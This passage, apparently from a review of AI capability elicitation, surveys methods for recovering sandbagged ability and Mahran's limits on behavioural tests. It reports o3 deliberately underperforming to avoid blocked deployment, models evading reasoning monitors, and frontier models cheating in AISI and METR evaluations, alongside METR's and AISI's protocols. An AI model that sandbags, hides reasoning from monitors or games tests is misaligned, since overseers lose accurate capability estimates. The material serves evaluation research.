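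Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap on school science questions, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples were enough to find the direction, and a direction found on school science also recovered knowledge of hazardous biology. The method also worked on models trained with reinforcement learning to answer wrongly when the prompt described an evaluation.

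The method worked less well outside multiple-choice questions. Le and colleagues recovered nearly all the hidden coding ability of three models specialised for programming, but only 39% in a general model, whose ordinary coding also got worse. Both the method and fine-tuning failed completely on a model locked by circuit breaking. On another circuit-broken model, from Hofstätter and colleagues, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the letter of the answer. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

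A larger obstacle for evaluators is that the method needs examples of honest behaviour from a model that may never behave honestly when tested. Le and colleagues mostly got these examples by using the password. Without it, recovery on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from about 90% to about 28%. They also found that a direction taken from a model instructed to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model trained to underperform.

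The other paper, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, targets attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. The researchers measured how strongly the heads' outputs varied together, first when the model was told to answer correctly and then when it was told to underperform. They either switched off the heads whose links to their usual group weakened most or trained a small adjustment to each one. The table shows MMLU accuracy for four models instructed to underperform.

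| Model | No elicitation | Five worked examples | Examples, with heads switched off | Adjusted heads | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 15.6% | 19.4% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 56.1% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 20.0% | 47.1% | 76.8% | 74.5% |

Adjusting the heads did slightly better than fine-tuning, and its results varied much less from run to run. For Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation was 1.3 points, compared with 19.3 for fine-tuning. Switching heads off helped Llama a great deal when the prompt also contained worked examples, but otherwise the gains were mostly modest.

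These cases are easy because a tester could delete the instruction to underperform. Models with the behaviour trained into their weights are a better test, and the advantage was less consistent on them. On two password-locked Mistral models, adjusting the heads gave about 52% accuracy, well above fine-tuning, but five worked examples did better on one model and about as well on the other. On two circuit-broken models, switching heads off added at most 0.3 points, while adjusting them did about as well as full fine-tuning on one model and 10 points better on the other. The researchers don't claim that the weakened links cause sandbagging.

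### Can a behavioural test rule out an ability?

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that no test of behaviour can show that a model lacks an ability unless the evaluator assumes the model is cooperating. Similarly, someone with normal colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind by giving the same answer to red and green cards. Someone who can't tell the cards apart can't pretend to have normal vision, because they will answer both cards alike and get one wrong.

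For AI models, the argument has four premises:

1. An evaluator who tests behaviour sees only the model's replies.
2. Each reply depends only on what the model perceives in the current input, with no memory of earlier ones.
3. If a stronger model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, then some way of replying would make it match the weaker model exactly.
4. Two models that always reply identically give an evaluator identical evidence, whatever the test.

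The third premise follows from a short derivation. Let P_C(s) be what the weaker model perceives in input s, and let E_C be the rule that turns this into a reply. The stronger model perceives P_B(s), which contains at least as much, so some function h recovers the weaker model's view: P_C(s) = h(P_B(s)). The stronger model could therefore give the reply

E_C(h(P_B(s))),

which is exactly what the weaker model would say. A failed test is then evidence of inability only if the model is cooperative, which Mahran defines as passing whenever the distinctions it can draw allow it to.

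The derivation shows that a perfect imitation exists, but a real model would still have to find it. Mahran acknowledges that the model must know how the evaluator expects its target to behave, including which mistakes it would make. Cedar came close enough to fool the investigators, but researchers had trained it to do so. Mahran also cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models had to sandbag while hiding it from a monitor that read their reasoning and answers. The monitor caught most of the successful attempts, missing between 16% and 36% of them.

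The second premise excludes agents that remember earlier parts of a test, but the main conclusion hardly depends on that premise. If an agent with memory behaved exactly like a weaker agent throughout a test, the test would still produce the same evidence for both.

The argument's first premise is the easiest to reject, because evaluators can do more than read replies. Mahran accepts that fine-tuning a model or adding noise to its weights produces a different model, to which the limit on testing the original doesn't apply. One demonstration restored Cedar's performance even though its replies hadn't revealed that it was withholding ability. Evaluators still have to assume that the model can't resist the training, but this is a weaker assumption than full cooperation.

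Adding noise is a less dependable way to recover a withheld ability. It recovered at most 3% of the performance gap in the password-locked models that Le and colleagues tested. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that the best score with noise was on average 9% higher than the score without it on tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed, and 4% higher on tasks where they did not.

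The argument also concerns proof, and a failed test can still be useful evidence. In the earlier example, a failed search with methods that work nine times in ten lowered the probability of an ability from 50% to about 9%, but that assumed a cooperative model. Now let w be the chance that a model with the ability would withhold it so well that these methods always fail. The probability after a failed search becomes

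[1 − 0.9(1 − w)] / [2 − 0.9(1 − w)].

This is 16% if w is 10%, and 35% if w is 50%. A safety assessment based on behavioural tests therefore needs an estimate of how likely the model is to sandbag, and evidence for that estimate.

### Do deployed models sandbag?

The most direct evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one test, o3 learned that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Nobody told it to underperform. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI reports that a version from late in capabilities training, before any safety training, deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%.

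OpenAI also ran a version of the test in which a low score would block deployment. During capabilities training, o3 reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the version that gave it a reason to underperform. This is close to the experiment that changes the consequences and keeps the questions the same, although OpenAI compared the model's reasoning, not its scores. Mahran mentions an older experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus also appear to have underperformed without being told to.

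Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, is more common than sandbagging. Over the same stage of o3's training, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in ability tests, though o3 reasoned more about graders and oversight in both kinds of test. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

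The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a November 2026 review by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats evaluation awareness as part of the wider question of whether results from fixed tests hold in real use. The company also monitors its models during training and deployment and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour.

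Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

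*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes contrary evidence from an Anthropic system card. When Anthropic suppressed one of a Claude model's internal signals of being in a test, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, which suggests that awareness of the test had been making the model look better than it was. The two findings are compatible, since a model that recognises a test may still guess wrongly what the testers want to see. But both concern how models tend to behave, and neither shows a model hiding an ability.

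None of these reports describes a deployed model concealing a dangerous ability in an ordinary capability test. The o3 result comes from an artificial scenario in which the model was told what it would lose by doing well. The evidence that evaluators can recover withheld ability comes from models that researchers had trained or instructed to underperform. Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on sandbagging that arises naturally.

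Repeating the test might be enough when a model underperforms only intermittently, as o3 did. A model that underperforms in 10.8% of independent attempts would do so three times in a row only about 0.13% of the time, so counting the best of three attempts would remove most of the effect. Repetition would be far less useful with a model like Oak, which underperformed consistently on one kind of task.

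## Can elicitation make a model look more able than it is?

Scoring a model on the best of several attempts helps an evaluator who suspects sandbagging, but keeping the best of many results can also overstate what the model can do. A measured score is a lower bound on ability only if the model's successes are genuine. Luck, a scaffold tuned to the test, hints, memorised answers and cheating can all produce false successes.

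### The best of twenty equal prompts

Suppose a tester scores 20 prompts on 100 questions each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. If their errors are independent, the highest score will typically be about 59%.

The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 points. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, one prompt scores below x with probability Φ((x − 50)/5), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. All 20 prompts score below x with probability

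[Φ((x − 50)/5)]²⁰.

This equals one half when Φ is 0.966, so (x − 50)/5 is about 1.82 and x is about 59.1. With 200 prompts, the best score would be about 64%. With 20 prompts and 1,000 questions, it would be only about 53%.

The tester can remove the bias by running the winning prompt on 100 new questions. Its expected score there is 50%, because the luck that made it win doesn't affect its score on new questions. The new score will often be several points off, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the tester then compares more prompts on the new questions and keeps the best, the bias returns.

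*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes this problem from that of a model learning its test questions. The bias comes entirely from the tester's choice.

Real prompts differ from the example in two ways. A question that is easy under one prompt tends to be easy under the others, so scores on the same questions rise and fall together, which leaves less room for one prompt to get lucky. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 equal prompts would show about 57%. Some prompts are also genuinely better. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement error has one of σ, the real share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is, on average,

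τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points and measurement noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points. The highest-scoring of 20 prompts would then appear about 11 points better than the average prompt, but its true advantage would be about 3 points.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a noise model of this kind on prompts that language models had rewritten. The experimenters chose the rewrite that scored best on a set of 8 to 256 questions, then measured it on separate questions. The share of the gain that remained on the separate questions was about what the noise model predicted.

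Leaderboards have the same problem when readers look only at the top model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrected the scores on 14 benchmarks for this effect, which changed the leader's score by more than one point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, the leader was not clearly ahead of at least one other model.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that other researchers had used many examples to choose a prompt, then claimed that the model could learn the task from a handful. They gave nine models five examples of each of 41 kinds of factual question, and chose among about a dozen prompts using only those five. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, which earlier work had found with held-out examples. Choosing with five examples closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best.

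In that case the best prompt really was better, so the score was mostly sound, but the claim about how little data the model needed was exaggerated. This matters for elicitation because an ordinary user without an answer key may be unable to find the prompt that an evaluator found with one.

### Do tuned scaffolds work on other tasks?

A scaffold has many more parts to adjust than a prompt, and developers often adjust them while watching the score on one benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an automated version of this, in which a model reads records of failed runs and rewrites the scaffold. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the command-line benchmark in AISI's experiment on computing budgets. They tuned the scaffold on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and tested that version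 on the remaining 34.

Three models had an average success rate of 63.2% on the test tasks with either the original scaffold or the tuned one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points with the tuned scaffold, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a real gain of a few points.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) is evidence that some tuning does carry over to another model and to new tasks. Its developers tuned a scaffold with GPT-5.4, froze it and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.6% on tasks not used for tuning. It rose from 68% to 76% on the tuning tasks, but there were so few of these that chance may explain why the gain was larger. The starting scaffold had only a command line, so part of Sonnet's improvement may have come from adding features that any good scaffold has.

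Further training can also fit a model to a particular scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) ran fine-tuned coding agents in scaffolds other than the one used in their training, and each did worse in at least one. Their scores also varied much more between scaffolds than those of the same models before fine-tuning. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a model trained to repair software in one scaffold was no better than the original model at writing single functions. The paper attributes the problem more to a lack of varied benchmarks than to the model's developers, who would have had to build a new test to discover it.

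Ranking models with a single scaffold is more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings from different scaffolds agree, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

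### Comparisons at equal cost

An elaborate scaffold usually uses more compute than a simple one, so it can score higher just by giving the model more chances. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by giving each method the equivalent of five attempts per task. The first column of results shows success when the methods had no access to the benchmark's automatic tests. The second shows success when they could use the tests and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

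| Method | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold rewritten for all tasks together | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Rewriting the scaffold for all tasks together did worse than trying again with the old one. A developer who compared only the first and fourth rows of the last column would have credited the new scaffold with an 11-point gain, but five attempts with the old scaffold gained 14 points. Wang and colleagues report a much wider gap, 82.0% for repeated attempts against 69.7% for the rewritten scaffold, but they used the tests to pick the best of five separate attempts with the old scaffold and counted only one with the rewritten scaffold.

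On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could change only how it played and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold. Both versions had 2,000 actions but not necessarily the same number of tokens. The agent wrote tools to suit each game, so the higher score doesn't show that the scaffold would help on other tasks.

*Caesar* (2026) also reports an advantage at similar cost, for a web research agent tested by its own developers. They limited the agent to 250 steps to match the estimated $5 per question for Google's Deep Research. The agent scored 26.2, and Deep Research scored 24.4.

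Such matches are approximate. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains that an agent chooses its own actions, so nobody knows in advance how many tokens a task will take. Agents with the same success rate can also spend very different amounts. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a small model completed the same software task in all seven scaffolds, but the most expensive run cost 139 times as much as the cheapest.

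### Help that contains part of the answer

Testing on new questions does not show whether the scaffold, rather than the model, is solving them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, scaffolds written by stronger models raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 48.8% to about 76% on questions about what people know and believe. The stronger models never saw the test questions, so they could not have written the answers into the scaffolds. But the questions in BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, follow a pattern that a shortcut can exploit, and the best scaffold reached 100% on that benchmark.

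That score correctly describes the model and scaffold together. It is much weaker evidence of GPT-5.4-mini's own understanding of other people, because a stronger model had worked out the method. Together, the model and scaffold would score just as high on new questions with the same pattern, but they might not on others.

One hint can account for nearly all of a model's success rate. Suppose a task has four steps, and a model succeeds 80% of the time at three of them but only 1% of the time at the fourth. Without help, it completes the task in about 0.5% of attempts (0.8³ × 0.01). If the tester supplies the hard step, the model succeeds in 51% of attempts. That figure is informative if the user already knows the hard step, but otherwise it overstates how often the model would succeed. The same applies to oracle feedback and to crediting the best of several answers.

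Sometimes a scaffold contains benchmark data by mistake. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) dropped one scaffold from its analysis of TAU-bench, a benchmark for agents, because leaked data had invalidated the results. The scaffold included worked examples, and the leak was discovered only through an automated search of the agents' logs.

### Memorised solutions

A model may also have seen the answers during training. If it has memorised a share m of the solutions and would solve a share p of the remaining problems itself, its score is

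m + (1 − m)p.

If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's problems and can solve half of the rest, it scores 60%. Splitting a public benchmark into a development set and a test set doesn't remove the effect of memorisation, because the model may have seen both. The tester needs problems written after the model's training data ended, and they must be as hard as the benchmark's, or the difference in difficulty will look like memorisation.

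When a model remembers a test's answers from training, its score can overstate its ability, and elicitation can make this error larger. A search for the best prompt will favour one that brings out remembered answers, and repeated attempts give the model more chances to recall them. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have trained on the public FrontierMath problems, which include the 12 they used. Some of the large improvement they found between older and newer models on that benchmark could therefore come from memory.

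A model with web access can look up benchmark answers it hasn't memorised. NIST cites a finding that performance fell by about 15% without access to the site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

### Cheating by the model

Looking up a published solution is one form of cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built the task. Under this definition, a model can cheat without intending to deceive anyone or even breaking an explicit rule.

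In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analysed how often five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. A run counted if the model did something outside the task's scope or against its rules in order to take a shortcut. AISI had a language model read the full record of each run, and refined this monitor repeatedly to reduce false alarms. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, these were the results:

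| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* also reports. The monitor can miss some attempts to cheat, so the rates are lower bounds. They don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores, because many attempts may have failed, and a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

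AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has gone undetected in those results. It doesn't say whether it counts a run with detected cheating as a failure, repeats it or leaves it out. Asking the model can't replace these checks, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases of cheating, the reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action.

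The scoring rule can matter more than anything else about the test. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
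| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Cheating can be much more common when nobody forbids it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges from Cybench. The models had web access and were not told to avoid using it to find solutions. They passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, two of them without any sign of cheating.

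Passes obtained by cheating made up about 15% of all attempts in that experiment, compared with at least 0.3% in Hamin and Edelman's Cybench records. Kouremetis and colleagues used a broader definition of cheating and chose to leave out the usual warnings, so the higher figure is a poor estimate of the rate in carefully run evaluations. A plain instruction to solve the challenges legitimately reduced the share of attempts with any cheating from 33.0% to 18.6%, and a sterner instruction reduced it to 8.5%.

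It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no trend across the five models it tested. But NIST describes an experiment in which researchers made common benchmarks impossible to pass honestly, and the more capable models generally cheated more.

### A score that is too low or too high

A safety evaluator worries mainly that a score will be too low. A score that is too high is the greater risk for a company choosing a model to buy or a scientist comparing two training methods, so safeguards against inflated scores are more useful to them.

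Setting aside a fresh test set leaves fewer tasks for improving the prompt and makes the final score less precise. If experts have written only 40 tasks for some dangerous ability, holding out half of them raises the standard error of a 50% score from about 8 percentage points to 11. A safety evaluator might reasonably tune the prompt on all 40 and accept a score that is somewhat too high, but a buyer comparing two models with similar scores could not.

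Comparing models on equal budgets is right for a buyer who will pay the same for either product, but it can hide what an attacker with more money could do. Scientists learn little about a model's reasoning from a solution it memorised, but a dangerous procedure is just as useful to an attacker whether the model memorised it or worked it out.

Counting every cheated run as a failure keeps buyers from overestimating a model, but it can lead safety evaluators to underestimate it. With no warning against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 Cybench challenges, but only eight of them legitimately. When Kouremetis and colleagues told it not to cheat, it passed 20, all legitimately. It could therefore solve most of the challenges it had cheated on, and a score of eight would have understated its ability by more than half. Removing the opportunity to cheat and rerunning the test gives buyers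 and evaluators a more accurate score.

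## How do evaluators carry out an elicitation, and when may they stop?

An evaluator who finds a fault in a test run must decide whether to fix it and rerun the task, and how long to keep looking for more faults. METR published guidelines for both decisions in 2024, mainly for tests of how well a model works on its own as an agent. An evaluator who follows them should be able to estimate the results of a moderate amount of elicitation without doing all of it.

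### METR's procedure

1. The evaluator fine-tunes the model at least enough that it follows instructions and uses tools properly, and puts it in the best available scaffold. The scaffold must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and handle tasks too long for its memory. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.
2. On the development set, the evaluator looks for the main causes of failure and tries to remove them through training or a better scaffold. This continues until no easily fixed failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every other major cause. If new causes keep appearing, dealing with the top five is enough.
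3. The evaluator runs the finished agent on the test set. Someone reads every run that got less than full marks and writes down why. The evaluator corrects the easily fixed failures and leaves the others.
4. The evaluator checks the scores for red flags.
5. To check the procedure itself, the evaluator applies it to a well-known reference model, such as GPT-4, and sees whether the score is reasonable. METR also suggests trying it on a password-locked model, whose final score should ideally be the same as without the lock.
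6. The evaluator writes a report and makes two declarations: that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe their safety margin is large enough.

Many of the red flags are patterns in the scores. An agent should almost always succeed on the easiest tasks and almost never on the hardest. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, while a few successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. If repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may sometimes crash. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks.

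If the total score falls significantly after an evaluator excludes or repeats faulty runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because a developer that wants its model to look safe benefits from a low score.

### Three kinds of failure

The score depends heavily on how the evaluator classifies failures in steps 2 and 3.

| Type | Meaning | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
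| Spurious | A small fix would remove it on almost any task | An ethical refusal; a bug that cuts off the instructions; an unchecked answer submitted with plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun, correct it and continue the run, or count the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix, and the model may be unable to learn the skill easily | Misunderstanding a difficult technical idea; failing to use information from earlier in the text | Leave it as a failure |
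| Trade-off | A fix is easy for one kind of task but may cause problems on others | Checking each step so carefully that the tokens run out; a browser that misreads certain websites | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and accept any failures that remain |

METR gives some tests for recognising a spurious failure. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to spot and correct the failure, and it should recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a habit that a little training could probably correct. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty, the problem is more likely to be poor judgement. A failure caused by missing knowledge can also be spurious, such as when a model doesn't know today's date, which one line in every prompt could supply. But supplying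 a fact that matters for only one task would be giving the model a hint.

As a simple fix, METR suggests telling an agent how many tokens it has left, so that it doesn't submit an unchecked answer too early. The agents in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) can look up their remaining time and tokens at any point.

Suppose an agent makes 100 test runs, of which 45 succeed, 15 fail spuriously and 40 fail for real reasons. The uncorrected score is 45%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 60%, which is the most generous treatment, because an agent that gets past a formatting error may still fail for another reason. If the evaluator instead assumes that those 15 runs would succeed at the same rate as the other 85 once fixed, the score is 53%. METR allows either treatment, so a reader needs to know which one the evaluator chose.

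Someone outside the team can check the classification by reading the transcripts. Every run counted as a failure needs a written explanation. The run must be a real failure, a trade-off, or a failure whose cause either didn't appear on the development set or remained after the required work there.

METR makes successes harder to discount than failures. An evaluator who suspects a spurious success may alter the task and rerun it only if the software has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task is much easier than it first seemed. Without this restriction, an evaluator could lower a worrying score by calling the successes flukes. METR recommends leaving out a task if there is specific evidence that the model memorised a solution, but a surprisingly high score isn't enough.

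### What happened when METR used the categories

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected.

METR later applied the categories to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it had tested on 77 tasks. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these as spurious (51%), 68 as real (45%) and six as trade-offs (4%). At the same rate, 28 of the 55 failures in the invented example would be spurious, and counting them as successes would raise the agent's score from 45 to 73.

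METR also tested whether fixing a spurious mistake would lead to success. It chose ten failed runs in which GPT-4o had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR went back to that point in each run, sampled several next actions and continued with the first one that didn't repeat the mistake. It did this each time the mistake recurred. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens.

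A scaffold could probably make this correction automatically, because the older GPT-4-Turbo recognised the mistake in all 20 cases METR showed it. However, METR had chosen a mistake it expected to be easy to fix, and some of the four runs might have succeeded on an ordinary retry. The result also suggests that counting every spurious failure as a success is too generous. At a rate of four in ten, the 15 spurious failures in the example would add six successes, bringing the score to 51.

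METR did only limited elicitation on GPT-4o and didn't complete the whole procedure. Its final assurance was narrower than the one in the guidelines. METR said only that it knew of no way to substantially improve performance within a few hours.

METR found that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did not outperform the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A small amount of work on the scaffold had already improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended. METR therefore had to stop sooner than its own guidelines advise.

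Developers can save an outside evaluator some of this work. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex scaffold, access to the model's raw chain of thought, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. In return for sensitive information, METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its post. This makes the post a less independent assurance, even if OpenAI changed nothing.

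### AISI's protocol

UK AISI's 2025 protocol is a checklist that treats elicitation as a series of experiments. AISI wrote it so that its own teams could reproduce and compare one another's results. The researcher first needs a baseline, the score from a suitable starting set-up, to measure how much a new prompt or scaffold adds. The researcher also chooses a type of analysis and runs a pilot study, a small trial that can reveal a broken tool or an unclear instruction before the expensive runs begin.

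The checklist also covers keeping test data out of tuning and allowing for differences between the tuning and test tasks. Researchers report both failed and successful techniques so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Reporting failures also helps outsiders see how many set-ups were tried to get the best score, and a long list of them is some evidence that no easy improvements remain.

Other items concern craft, such as fixing glaring failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as still evolving.

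The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites AISI's protocol and suggests that evaluators experiment by hand on two to five tasks, tune the set-up on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb. A very large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning set, and a small one leaves too few tasks for a precise final score. If 25 of 100 tasks are kept for the final score, a result of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

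The Network also recommends alternating small trial runs with larger ones before the full evaluation, and recording every change, the reason for it and its effect. Comparing early results with the developer's published scores can reveal that the company hosting the model is running a compressed or wrongly configured version, a problem that no prompt would make up for.

METR's guidelines are looser than the Network's in one respect. The Network tells evaluators not to use the final set until they have finished tuning, while METR lets them correct spurious failures that first appear on that set. This avoids recording a software bug as a lack of ability, but it gives evaluators more discretion after they have seen the results, so METR wants an outsider to be able to check the transcripts.

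### When the score stops rising

Evaluators have a reason to stop when extra work no longer improves the score, although the way they ran the test may have caused the plateau. When they increase the token budget, they can judge whether the capability curve has leveled off by how much the score is still rising at the budget limit.

McFadyen and colleagues point out that limits on time or turns can produce a false plateau. In their experiment, Claude Opus 4's performance on Humanity's Last Exam levelled off without feedback, but was still improving at the same token limit when the model was told whether each answer was right. The number of answers allowed also matters. Models got 90% of the gain from repeated answers within three submissions on FrontierMath, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

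AISI plans to set "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token budget until the share of tasks a model solves at least twice (its reach) stops growing. It hopes that reporting reach and reliability at each budget will help distinguish a model with little ability from one that ran out of tokens.

This test needs a good number of unsolved tasks. Suppose a model has failed 30 tasks and still solves none of them when the budget is doubled. If the larger budget were enough for 10% of tasks like these, the evaluator would still see no improvement about 4% of the time, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. With only ten unsolved tasks, this would happen about 35% of the time.

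Random differences between runs can also hide a small gain. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends calculating what completed runs would have scored under lower limits, so that the same runs supply every point on the curve. This method can't show what would have happened above the original limit. Success rose with spending on the hacking tasks in Cybench, but on BOTS v1, a network defense test, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score for less money than some lower-scoring runs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a budget sufficient for one kind of security work is enough for another.

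Measuring a curve precisely enough to choose a budget from it can be very expensive. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) considers tests in which a model answers a question several times and a checker picks the best answer. Someone who chooses the number of answers after looking at the whole curve may pick a point that looks good by luck, so all the points have to be accurate at once. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a standard design needs 192,000 answers to measure 64 points on the curve to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. The paper's more efficient method needed 79,133 answers in a study using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That many agent runs would cost about $790,000 at $10 each, the average cost of AISI's largest cybersecurity runs.

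Sometimes an evaluator only needs to show that a score is below a threshold. In its protocol for evaluating dangerous autonomy, METR recommends rerunning all the tasks until the 95% confidence interval is entirely below the threshold, or else treating the model as above the threshold. An evaluator who checks repeatedly has to correct for this, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. If the model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a single check has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval entirely below it. Checking after each of five equal batches raises the chance of getting at least one such interval to about 7%.

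Tokens and repeated runs are easy to count, but better prompts and scaffolds take human work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate doesn't show how much each further unit of engineering effort would add. An evaluator could plot the best development score against the weeks spent. If four successive weeks added 12, 6, 2 and 0 points, it might be reasonable to stop. But the curve might have flattened only because that team ran out of ideas.

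### Could another team do better?

Under METR's basic test, elicitation is sufficient if another team couldn't quickly and predictably improve the score. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and less than $2 million, partly because it considered a month a reasonable delay to a release. If a developer's own team can't get much more from a model in that time, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will without a large effort.

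METR advises caution because the team may have missed a simple trick by bad luck, and because general progress in building agents may later make a large improvement easy. It requires only that evaluators know of no approach that would predictably produce a large gain within a week, and accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce such a gain. To check the declaration afterwards, METR suggests having a second team try to beat the score.

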